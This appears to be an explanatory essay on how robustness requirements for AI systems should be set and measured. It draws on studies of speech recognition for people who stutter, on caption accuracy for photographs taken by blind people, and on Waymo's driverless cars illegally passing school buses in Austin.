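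Better endpointers could ease the trade-off between interrupting speakers and responding slowly. *Voice Agents* (2026), an overview of the field, describes newer ones that use the meaning of a sentence so far to predict when the speaker will finish. But the gains can be small. In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish speech, an agent that waited for a fixed length of silence had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to limit interruptions to 10% of the pauses within turns. A model that also scored the text shortened the wait by about a tenth of a second.

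### Intended and verbatim transcripts

In its second change to the transcripts, Apple assumed that users want their repetitions removed. Several survey respondents had complained about seeing them in dictated messages, but other people need a record of exactly what the speaker said.

Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, asked 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists which kind of transcript they preferred. The people who stutter generally preferred intended transcripts, which give the message without the stuttering, because they want to communicate. The pathologists preferred verbatim transcripts, which keep every repetition and filler, because they use them to assess patients and plan therapy. About 42% of the people who stutter did not use voice tools at all, and many of the others repeated an old complaint that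 assistants stop listening during blocks. Toyin and colleagues call this "Impatient ASR" (automatic speech recognition).

The same team reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech, published between 2010 and October 2025. Fewer than 20% reported working with people who stutter or with speech-language pathologists, though others may have done so without reporting it. Most of the reported work involved collecting and labeling data (24 papers), and much less involved evaluating a system (seven). The research has moved away from what these groups ask for. Both groups preferred tools that show when stuttering occurs in a recording to tools that only report whether it occurs. Although 72 papers had "detection" in their titles, only six located stuttering in time.

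This survey also has a weakness in how it involved people who stutter. Two pathologists helped design both questionnaires, including the one for people who stutter, and the respondents came through pathologists' networks and local communities. Recruiting this way probably made it harder to reach people with no interest in therapy, who may be the most likely to want their stuttering left in.

*Cripping AI* reports that many people who stutter would like the option of verbatim captions in video calls, to make stuttering more normal and to show that it is part of who they are. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026), one participant recalled a job interview in which her stutter was mistaken for incompetence, and wished she had an accurate record to use as evidence. For voice commands and text messages, the study's participants wanted transcripts of what they meant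 to say. The preferred type of transcript depends at least as much on its purpose as on the person.

### Why one accuracy score cannot serve both

If someone says "I I want to uhmm go", an intended transcript reads "I want to go" and a verbatim transcript keeps all six words. Scoring the intended transcript against the verbatim reference gives an error rate of 33%, because two of the six words are missing. Scoring the verbatim transcript against the intended reference gives 50%, because it adds two words to a reference of four. No transcript can score zero against both references, so averaging the two error rates would penalise even a perfect transcript of either kind.

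In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested how much this matters by running 11 speech recognition models on 3,430 recorded samples from people who stutter and scoring each model against both kinds of transcript. These are the results for three of the models.

| Model | Error rate, intended | Rank | Error rate, verbatim | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.85% | 1 | 21.95% | 2 |
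| Whisper Large v3 | 16.13% | 2 | 25.01% | 3 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.43% | 5 | 17.20% | 1 |

The likely reason is that Canary and Whisper use the words they have already written to predict the next one, which tends to remove fragments and repetitions. The CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment, so its transcripts keep more of the stuttering. A buyer who looked only at the intended score would choose Canary, which is the worse tool for pathologists.

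Even with the right reference transcript, word error rate does not distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones. In the same study, Whisper's "20 percent" for "twenty percent" and Canary's "calgary center" for "Callier Center" each count as one wrong word in three.

Transcription requirements and reports of Apple's figures therefore both have to specify which transcript counts as correct. Apple's 9.9% error rate is measured against intended transcripts. Deleting repeated words lowers that rate almost by design, but would raise the error rate against verbatim transcripts. Apple's transcribers also had to guess what each speaker had meant to say, because nobody asked the speakers to check the transcripts.

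### Recordings and labels made with people who stutter

Most speech recognisers learn from recordings with few stutters, and people who do not stutter have usually labelled the stuttered speech that exists. Two projects gave people who stutter more control.

*AS-70* (Gong, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of Mandarin recordings that StammerTalk, a community of people who stutter, made with AImpower and several universities and companies. The set contains 48.8 hours of speech from 70 participants and two interviewers. Both interviewers stutter and co-wrote the paper. Participants talked with the interviewers online and read out 200 voice commands.

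The annotators who wrote the transcripts and labels did not stutter. A researcher who stutters trained them, correcting their practice examples until they needed no more feedback, and made the final check of every session. The annotators kept all repetitions in the transcripts and marked blocks, stretched sounds, and any fillers that were not a natural part of the speech. The work took about three times as long as it does for fluent speech.

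The other project, by Tang, Li and Wu at AImpower, began with a problem in an older English dataset. Sep-28k, which Lea and others published in 2021, consists of about 28,000 three-second podcast clips. Its annotators worked from written descriptions and examples, and often disagreed about what they heard. Two researchers who stutter later rechecked 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter. The original annotators had mostly marked stuttering that the researchers did not hear. For example, they marked a block in 251 clips where the researchers heard none, and missed one in 67. A typical mistake was to count a thoughtful "um" as stuttering. The researchers had favoured clips on which the original annotators agreed, so labels in the rest of the dataset may be worse.

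Tang, Li and Wu drafted new annotation rules and revised them in sessions with two AI professionals who stutter and two speech-language pathologists, one of whom also stutters. These sessions added several points to the draft:

- Annotators should listen for breathing and strain, which can reveal a block that produces no speech.
- They should check the sound on either side of each marked segment, because annotation software often marks off a silent block as if nobody were speaking.
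- One word can carry several labels, for instance when a speaker repeats a sound and then stretches it.
- The tips for recognising each kind of stutter are prompts for thought, and annotators should not apply them mechanically.

In the markup, annotators put repeated sounds and words in brackets. Deleting the brackets and their contents leaves the intended transcript, and deleting only the symbols leaves the verbatim one.

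The rule about silence is directly relevant to the cut-offs. Tang, Li and Wu argue that developers often trim silent blocks from training data as non-speech, and that this leads to interruptions. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model with and without the silences. One of their participants pointed out that engineers can work out the length of each pause from the block labels and the timing of the words. With enough recordings labelled this way, a requirement could specify how long an assistant must wait during a silence.

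People who stutter did not always agree on the labels either. In one session, two of them replayed a clip and still differed over whether it contained a light block. To allow for such differences, the team proposed replacing the usual majority vote with a series of reviewers who each revise the previous one's work. After revising the rules, the team showed four speakers the labels on their own recordings. One thought it was reasonable for an annotator to have marked her speech as repetition, but knew from experience that this is how she sounds during a block. Tang, Li and Wu acknowledge that their few participants were probably better off and more technically skilled than most. They have not yet shown that software trained on the new labels makes fewer errors.

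### How well current systems do

*Lost in Transcription* (Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) reports that six speech recognition systems had an average word error rate of 28.1% on recordings of people who stutter, and 10.5% when a synthetic voice read the same sentences without the stuttering. The best system, a version of Whisper, had rates of 12.1% and 6.3%. Stuttering may not account for the whole gap, because a synthetic voice is probably clearer than a person in an interview.

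*On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts* (2025) reports that large speech models still have high error rates on stuttered speech. The best intended score in the 2026 comparison, 13.85%, looks slightly worse than Whisper's two years earlier, but the two studies used different selections of recordings, so this does not mean that the technology has become worse. The comparison also covered only openly available models with default settings. Products that companies have tuned for stuttering may do better.

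Gong and colleagues found that further training on AS-70 reduced the character error rate of an older version of Whisper from 27.2% to 8.75%. Character error rate is the usual measure for Mandarin, and they calculated it against transcripts of what the speakers intended to say. Part of the improvement is an artefact, because the speakers in the training and test recordings read the same commands. In conversation, which is a fairer test, the rate fell from 17.8% to 10.2%. The study did not compare AS-70 with a dataset of stuttered speech made without the involvement of people who stutter, so it shows the value of having such recordings but not how much that involvement improved them.

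The benefit was greatest for people with a severe stutter, whose error rate fell from 95.3% to 18.9%. For those with a mild stutter, it fell to 5.2%. Only nine of the 70 participants had a severe stutter, and some of them were in the training data, so the 18.9% figure is based on a few people.

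## Image recognition and photographs taken by blind people

Some engineers who work on image recognition have based their robustness targets on human eyesight. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to a picture doesn't affect what people recognise in it, the change shouldn't affect what software recognises either. Earlier tests had covered either changes too slight for people to notice or an arbitrary range of visible ones, so Hu and colleagues ran experiments with people to find a range they could justify.

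### From eyesight to a formal requirement

They wrote two requirements, both limited to changes that people can tolerate. For accuracy, the software must be right at least as often on changed pictures as on the originals, or mₜ ≥ m₀, where m₀ is the accuracy on the originals and mₜ is the accuracy on pictures changed by no more than t. For consistency, the software must give a changed picture the same label as its original at least as often as it does when the change is barely noticeable. Testers can check consistency without knowing the correct labels, which saves a lot of labelling, but software that mistakes a van for a car in both versions will pass this check.

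To set t, Hu and colleagues measured how much a picture has changed by combining two existing scores of picture quality. One estimates whether people would notice the change. The other, visual information fidelity (VIF), compares the changed picture with the original and equals 1 when nothing is lost. The amount of visual change is 1 − VIF, or zero if the change is invisible or improves the picture. The editing software's settings would be a poor measure, because brightening may help the viewer with a dark photograph but hide the object in a pale one.

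About 2,000 crowdworkers then looked at pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they had seen a car. Hu and colleagues tested eight kinds of change, including blur, frost and brightness. For each kind they used 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures, and five people judged every picture. The researchers sorted the answers by the amount of visual change and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly. For blur, that point was a visual change of 0.98, so people could still spot cars in pictures that had lost nearly all their measured quality. It was 0.84 for frost and only 0.48 for random shifts in colour.

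None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though many of the shortfalls were tiny. Blur reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, from 99.61% to 99.21%. The largest loss was eight percentage points, on a set of much smaller pictures.

The test is also stricter with software than with people. The human range extends until people's accuracy has clearly fallen, so a slight fall within it doesn't count. A model passes only if the test establishes with 95% confidence that its accuracy has not fallen at all, so even a model with no true loss would usually fail. The results are better evidence of which models are weaker than of whether any is unsafe. For example, a model that ranked first of seven on compressed pictures in an existing benchmark came fifth when Hu and colleagues measured its loss of accuracy across the whole human range.

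### Whose perception sets the limit

The "human" in this requirement is an online worker who looks at a picture for a fifth of a second and decides whether it contains a car. That is a sensible standard for a driving system. A blind person may want to know whether a tin contains pears or peaches, and may have photographed it sideways with half the label out of view. The eight changes did not include rotation or bad framing, and the scale of visual change suits alterations such as blur, noise and brightness.

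The limits would also have been different with other viewers. Someone who can enlarge a photograph, rotate it and search online for similar packaging will recover far more from it than someone who glances at it. Hu and colleagues limited people's time to make the comparison with machines fair, not because users have so little time.

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying problem using the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's term "misfit". A wheelchair user fits a building that has a lift and misfits one that has only stairs, although the person is the same in both. The paper argues that blind people misfit image recognition because developers mostly train it on photographs by people who can see where they are pointing the camera. On this view, changing the software is at least as reasonable as training blind people to take pictures the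 way sighted people do.

Human eyesight is still a useful standard for blind people, many of whom already send photographs to sighted volunteers and know what level of service to expect. But this standard doesn't settle which details the helper should mention, or what software should do with a photograph that nobody can make out. Such photographs are common. VizWiz, a service launched in 2010, let blind people send a photograph and a question to sighted helpers, and researchers later turned such photographs and questions into a public dataset. According to *BLaVe-CoT* (2025), crowdworkers found about 28% of the dataset's questions difficult to answer.

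### What blind people said about captions

For *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind or low-vision adults in the United States, then built their test of image recognition around the answers. All the respondents used a screen reader and regularly had AI describe pictures for them, and more than 80% had a degree. The survey excluded people who had tried these tools and given up, so it may understate the problems.

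About two-thirds of respondents would always or mostly rely on AI alone to read a food label or to identify toiletries or an unknown item at home. More than 45% would do the same with a medicine label, even though several tools warn against it. Privacy was one reason, and 56% preferred AI when personal privacy mattered most. One respondent explained, "If I ask a human, someone will know." However, 53% preferred a person when safety mattered most. Most would also rather have a person help them find a product in a shop, partly because a person can guess which aisle to try.

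Respondents most often encountered captions that were accurate but left out something critical. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), this error scored 3.82, ahead of partly correct captions at 3.32 and completely invented ones at 2.66. An app might identify beans but not the kind, or describe everything about a lipstick except its colour. Partly correct captions could be more dangerous. One respondent's app identified tinned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

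Two-thirds of those who answered the question said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a caption, and 63% of all respondents usually needed two or three attempts. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps to guide the camera towards a product or its barcode, but of the 41 people who commented on the beeps, 27 had mixed or bad experiences. Be My AI, which uses a model from OpenAI, may suggest taking another picture, but only after the user has taken the first. Respondents often couldn't tell whether the problem was the light, the angle or the distance. One pointed out that many users were born blind and have no idea how photography works. Only six respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why an app had rejected a photograph.

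### How the survey shaped the test

Researchers often score captions by how closely the wording matches a reference, so "a can of Diet Coke" would score very well as a caption for a can of Coke Zero. Since respondents wanted exact details, Garg and colleagues required every caption to give the product, the brand and the variety, such as soup, Campbell's and low sodium. They accepted spelling mistakes and synonyms, but not "grilled chicken" for fried chicken. Four researchers judged all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written them.

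The survey also guided the choice of models. Apart from the captioning built into screen readers, respondents' three most popular apps for identifying products all ran on GPT-4-class models from OpenAI, so the team tested GPT-4.1, and added Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because respondents worried about where their photographs went, the team also tested two models that people can run on their own computers, Llama 3.2 from Meta and Molmo from the Allen Institute for AI.

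The researchers selected 1,859 photographs of single products from VizWiz, of which 729 had no quality problems and 1,130 had at least one. Sighted crowdworkers had already marked problems such as blur and bad framing. The researchers rechecked rotation, counting a product as rotated if it was more than 45 degrees from upright. The labelling took more than three months.

All the researchers were sighted, as were the people whose judgement determined which photographs entered the test. A photograph qualified only if at least three of five crowdworkers had managed to caption it, and the team dropped any product it couldn't identify with certainty. The test therefore contains only photographs that sighted people can make sense of, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues' approach, although these people could take their time. It also leaves out expiry dates and ingredients, which respondents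 had asked for but the researchers could not read reliably in the pictures. Blind people influenced what counted as a good caption, but sighted people decided what the photographs showed. People who stutter had more control over the labels in the Mandarin stuttering project, where a researcher who stutters checked every one, but labels for photographs have to be checked by sight.

### Results on clear and flawed photographs

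The percentages below are captions with all the required details correct.

| Model | No quality problem (729 photographs) | One problem (460) | Several problems (670) | All flawed photographs (1,130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% | 36.1% |

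Blind people took the clear photographs too, and the first column shows that the two best models had little trouble with those. The models had more difficulty with flawed photographs, 59% of which had more than one flaw. The worst combination for GPT-4.1 was blur with rotation, at 57%.

The best model lost 24 points, far more than the fractions of a point that ResNet50 lost in the car experiment. Much of the difference must come from the task, because a blurred car is still obviously a car, whereas blur removes the small print that distinguishes a tin of light red kidney beans from any other tin. GPT-4.1 identified a blurred tin of these beans, but Gemini described it as sliced strawberries, Llama as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chili.

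Respondents had a fairly good idea of what goes wrong, even though they couldn't see their photographs. They rated framing and blur as more harmful than rotation, and GPT-4.1's accuracy was 78% on photographs with only blur, 84% with only bad framing and 89% with only rotation. But they could not have known that models differ. Molmo's accuracy was lowest on rotated photographs, at 35%. A developer who fixed only the problems users complained about most would have missed this weakness, so the survey is useful alongside testing but can't replace it.

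Blind people at home may get better or worse results than the 75% that Garg and colleagues measured on flawed photographs. They scored each picture separately, but users often take several and piece the answers together, which could improve their results. But the test may overstate performance because it left out photographs that sighted people could not read and used products mainly from the United States. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed people who described, for example, an app that failed on goods from a Mexican grocery and text recognition that was useless for Korean.

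### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared 14 models, including recent versions of Gemini and Anthropic's Opus, to four people with normal vision. The people had named objects in greyscale photographs at eight levels of blur, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. Blur made every model less accurate. Seven models, including the three leading ones, lost as much accuracy as the people did, and no model tolerated more blur than the people did.

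That comes close to what Hu and colleagues asked for, at least for blur. But the task was to sort pictures into 16 broad object classes. A model can match people at telling a bottle from a chair and still be unable to read the dose on the bottle.

For fine detail, the closest evidence concerns scientific charts. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 for describing clear figures. Its score fell to 88.9 when it could infer the blurred information from the rest of the figure, and to 81.7 when it could not. Newer models seem to fill gaps well when the context allows it. On a food package, this may mislead as well as help, since the rest of the label often fits several flavours equally well. These studies used different pictures and tasks, so they don't show how much of the 24-point loss remains.

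### How blind people check an answer

An error does less harm if the user notices it. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in 2023 about how they notice errors. Some shake a tin, because beans and tomatoes sound different. Others recognise a shirt by its fabric, and one person used this to reject the colour an app gave. People compare the results of several apps or ask someone nearby. A teacher used Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone, then dialled it to check and reached the school counsellor. Many first test an app on things they already know, to learn where it fails.

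Blind users' ways of checking a result, such as touching the object or comparing apps, work best when the error is large. They can tell a carton of broth from a tin of tomatoes by touch, but not two flavours of the same drink. Comparing apps may only add to the doubt, as it did for someone whose apps described the same object as a clock and a hat. Users often don't know what the camera captured, so they can't tell whether an error came from the photograph or the model.

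Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how many errors people catch. Twelve blind and low-vision people, working at home, used an app to identify 15 groceries, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, in two rounds. They knew what the 15 products were and that their job was to spot mistakes. The app was wrong about a quarter of the time, and on average people caught 49% of its errors. They were certain or very certain of 84% of the wrong answers they accepted. They did not improve with practice, catching 51% of the errors in the first round and 46% in the second. Yet eight of the 12 said finding errors was not difficult.

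People can't report errors they didn't notice, so satisfaction scores are poor evidence of safety. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind and low-vision people use an app based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for two weeks. Its first descriptions of photographs contained no false details in 92% of cases. But when people asked follow-up questions, 22.2% of the responses were incorrect, and in another 10.8% the app declined to answer. Some errors were subtle, such as 100 milligrams of a medicine instead of 200. Participants still gave the app an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trust, and only 26 of 446 ratings were in the bottom two categories. Those low ratings typically came from people who had acted on an answer straight away or asked a sighted person. One participant's friend, for example,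 could see mould on a cheese that the app had said was free of it.

Contesting an answer is even harder. Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed valued being able to question a sighted helper ("is it dark blue?") and wanted the same from software. Be My AI accepts follow-up questions, but when one user asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was a white cane, it repeated that it was a hiking pole. That user knew the answer was wrong, but someone who asks an app about an unfamiliar pill bottle doesn't know enough to dispute a mistake.

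### A wrong answer or another photograph

An app that isn't sure can abstain and ask for another photograph. Abstaining mainly helps with mistakes the user would miss, because a user who catches a mistake will try again anyway. In Hong and Kacorri's experiment, users missed about half of the mistakes.

How sure an app should be before it answers depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a wrong answer is as bad for the user as taking C extra photographs, and one more photograph would settle the matter. If the chance of error is q, answering is on average as bad as taking q × C extra photographs, while asking for another photograph means taking one. The app should therefore ask whenever q is greater than 1/C. Someone choosing between two soups might set C at four, which makes an error rate of up to 25% acceptable, and that is about GPT-4.1's rate on flawed photographs. For an allergen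 or a medicine, C might be 100 or more, so even GPT-4.1's 1.5% error rate on clear photographs would be too high.

A good accuracy score doesn't guarantee that a model will admit when it can't read a detail, and can discourage it from doing so. Garg and colleagues counted a caption as incorrect if it lacked a required detail. "Great Value beans, but the kind is unreadable" would have scored the same as "sliced strawberries", although a blind person would much prefer the first caption. The instructions to the models also discouraged vague language. These choices were reasonable in a study of how much the models can recognise, but a developer who used the same score as an acceptance criterion would reward guessing.

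The evidence suggests that when a blind person photographs a packaged product, the app should be required to name the product, brand and variety if a sighted person with time to look could read them. This requirement would cover blurred, badly framed and rotated photographs, and combinations of these, in the proportions in which blind people take them. If the app couldn't establish a detail, it would have to say which one was missing and what to change in the next photograph. The requirement would also set separate limits on wrong details and unnecessary refusals, with a much stricter limit on wrong details for medicines and allergens.

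The list of details and the demand for usable advice come from the survey, and the photographic conditions come from VizWiz. Sighted people still judge what a photograph shows, but they now do so after more than a glance. The two limits still lack numbers. The surveys and interviews don't report how many extra photographs people would take to avoid one wrong medicine name.

It seems feasible for an app to tell users how to fix the worst flaws in their next photograph. In examples from *DistortBench* (2026), all five models shown recognised rotation and heavy blur, though even the best failed on subtler distortions. The app also needs to determine the cause of the model's uncertainty. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) distinguishes pictures that lack the necessary information from pictures that the model can't recognise even when the information is there. A better photograph fixes only the first problem.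 If the model can't recognise Mexican groceries, for example, the app should refer the user to a person instead of asking for another picture.

### The cost in refused answers

Any method of abstaining will also withhold some correct answers. Of the 1,130 flawed photographs, GPT-4.1 captioned 846 correctly and 284 incorrectly. A filter that held back 80% of the incorrect captions and 20% of the correct ones would reduce the incorrect captions reaching users from 284 to 57. But the app would then refuse 396 photographs, more than a third, including 169 it had captioned correctly. Such a filter isn't worth using to identify soup, but it probably is for medicine.

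Real filters may be worse than this imaginary one. They rely on the model's confidence to predict whether it is right, but Garg and colleagues point out that current models express their uncertainty poorly, and cite earlier work on similar photographs in which the best instructions to abstain reached an accuracy of only 78%. One person whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed doubted that an app could rate its own reading, because it has no original to compare the reading with. Others would have welcomed a rating to save time on hopeless scans, and some found it irrelevant.

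Hong and Kacorri's app answered "Don't know" whenever its confidence was too low. This happened in about eight of each person's 30 trials, and about twice in each of those. People usually responded by turning the product to show another side, a sensible guess, since the app gave no reason. They had to keep taking pictures until it named something, and about a quarter of the names were still wrong. Repeated attempts give a weak model more chances to make a confident mistake, so a fair test has to follow the whole exchange up to the answer the user accepts.

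Withholding only the doubtful part of a caption would lose less correct information than withholding the whole caption. Garg and colleagues recommend research on this, because many of their incorrect captions contained correct parts. But their survey respondents complained most about incomplete captions, so an app that leaves out an uncertain detail, such as a flavour, has to tell the user that it has done so.

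Users must also be able to tell whether an app has withheld an answer because it is uncertain or because a policy forbids it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that their app refused to read names and addresses on some people's letters but read out other people's salaries and medical labels. Taking another photograph can't overcome a policy refusal, but someone who doesn't know the reason may keep trying.

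Nearly half of Garg and colleagues' respondents already needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. Some had other disabilities that made it hard to hold a camera steady or turn a product, so each additional photograph was harder for them to take than for the average user. Garg and colleagues therefore prioritize better recognition of flawed photographs over better instructions for taking them. If a model can read a flawed photograph correctly, nobody has to choose between letting it guess and having it refuse to answer.

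## Driverless cars and school buses in Austin

Unlike blind people, who can stop using an app that misreads their photographs, children in Austin, Texas, never chose to share the road with Waymo's driverless taxis. In autumn 2025 some of these cars drove past school buses while pupils were getting on or off. The school district filmed the cars, counted the offences and demanded that Waymo stop driving during the school run.

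A US school bus has flashing red lights and a stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from its side. Passing the bus while the arm is out is illegal in every state, because a child may be about to cross. Vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) figures quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. NHTSA is the federal agency that oversees vehicle safety and recalls.

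### How the district found the passes

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm on the other side. The agency learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

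The Atlanta case prompted officials in Austin to check their own video. The school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally. A contractor screens the footage and sends likely offences to the district's police, who decide whether to post a citation to the car's owner. No bus driver had reported a Waymo. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that officials discovered the violations only when they reviewed the video.

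By 20 November, the Austin Independent School District had counted 19 times that Waymo's driverless cars had illegally passed its school buses since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Its lawyers set out the evidence in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one video, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the passes happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

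Those five passes were weaker evidence against the update than the district believed. Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, so some of the cars may still have been running the old software.

Waymo's own monitoring also detected the problem, picking up a first incident on 22 September. In October its engineers found a cause while investigating a rise in such events. The Atlanta video was public by then, so nobody can tell how quickly the company would have acted without it. The district's bus cameras made their clearest contribution later, when they recorded passes after Waymo thought it had fixed the fault. A district without cameras on its buses could not have provided this evidence.

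### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the cars had by mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. With the November update, clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying still for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

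The streets and buses were the same as before, but the company had updated the cars' software. A system like this has to meet its robustness requirement again after every release, because a car that stopped for school buses in July might not stop for them in September.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts that this fault explains all the passes, because many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, reported something similar in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Hafezizadeh had seen some cars treat a bus like a stop sign, pausing and then driving on, which fits Waymo's explanation, but had also seen cars that never stopped, which fits it badly. If there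 were several faults, correcting one would have reduced the passes without ending them. The November update included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, but Waymo's filing gives no details.

### Average safety and a rule for one situation

Waymo refused to suspend its service. Pickford said the company "disagreed with our risk assessment". Waymo did not answer when Reuters asked why, according to the copy of the story in the AI Incident Database.

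Waymo publicly pointed to its overall record, saying its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* cites two independent analyses that support Waymo's broader claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

Neither side wrote its position as a robustness requirement, but each can be put in that form.

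| Part | Waymo's public defence | The district's demand |
|---|---|---|
| System | Waymo's whole fleet | Every Waymo car near an Austin school bus |
| Behaviour | The cars avoid injuring pedestrians | The car stops and stays stopped |
| Condition | All driving | A school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out |
| Acceptance criterion | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | No passes |

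A fleet can meet the first requirement and fail the second. None of the passes led to a collision, so they did not add to the injury count. Suppose that one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child. At 1.5 passes a week, Austin would have 54 in a 36-week school year, which means about one injury every 18 years. The fleet would be driving some 100 million miles a year, so the average would hide that injury, much as it hid the errors for permit applicants with a tremor.

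The same arithmetic can also support Waymo's case. One injury in 18 years is a small risk, and a halt would carry risks too, because people who couldn't get a Waymo at eight in the morning might travel in a car driven by a person. If human drivers injure 12 times as many pedestrians, taking the safer cars off the road for just over eight hours a day might cause more injuries than it prevented. But this argument depends on an invented injury rate, and nobody knows the real one. It also justifies extra danger to children at bus stops by the reduced danger to pedestrians elsewhere in the city.

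Waymo also noted in its filing that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians keep working while a car passes a bus. This reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. In January 2026, near a school in Santa Monica, California, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car and a Waymo struck her. She had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). A human driver might also have hit her, possibly harder. The law makes drivers stop for school buses because they cannot count on reacting in time when a child runs into the road.

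Koopman proposes a standard between the two in the table. Under it, a robotaxi should be at least as safe in each specific situation as a careful and competent human driver would be. This doesn't require perfection, but a good overall record would not excuse a failure in a clear-cut case, just as a motorist could not contest a school bus ticket by citing years of safe driving.

Waymo accepted part of this. Good Morning America reported that Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo manager, told ABC News that people shouldn't "expect perfection", but also that "just operating safely isn't enough" and the cars must follow the rules. The company also believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these encounters, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. That claim is about the situation in dispute, unlike the figure for pedestrian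 injuries.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing how often each meets a stopped school bus and how often each passes it. The comparisons people made in Austin lacked the number of encounters. By mid-January the district had recorded 24 passes by Waymo and more than 7,000 by everyone else, but Waymo had only about 200 cars in the city. Koopman divided 24 by 200 to get 12%, against roughly 1% for human drivers. But a taxi that works all day meets far more school buses than a family car that is parked for most of it. Pickford pointed out that about 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept offending. This comparison has the same weakness, since one company's software was driving all 200 cars and so met far more buses than any one person would. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many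 times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

### Proving that a car will always stop

No amount of testing can establish that a car meets the district's criterion of no passes. If a car stops correctly in all n trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 encounters would therefore take about 3,000 encounters without a mistake.

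A restriction on operating hours avoids the problem, because a parked car can't pass a bus. In effect the district offered to remove the difficult condition for as long as the cars could not meet the standard. Koopman recommends the same in engineers' terms. Every driverless car has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, and Waymo should have taken stopped school buses out of that domain until it had a proven fix. Koopman suggests some narrower ways to do this than an eight-hour halt:

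- The cars could avoid scheduled bus stops at the times when buses use them, since districts publish both.
- They could avoid the buses themselves, which the Austin district has tracked with an app since 2016.
- They could treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show.

Waymo has since restricted its cars because of other hazards. In April 2026 it tightened their weather limits while it worked on a remedy for cars that drove into standing water, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). It also limited freeway driving until it had dealt with a fault around construction zones, according to another filing with NHTSA (2026). The Austin demand went further in one respect, since it would have stopped all rides in the city for a third of every school day.

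### The recall and a test with seven buses

The district could not order Waymo to stop driving, but it had the regulator's attention. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during the hours the district had named, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board considered the problem, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and filed the papers on 10 December.

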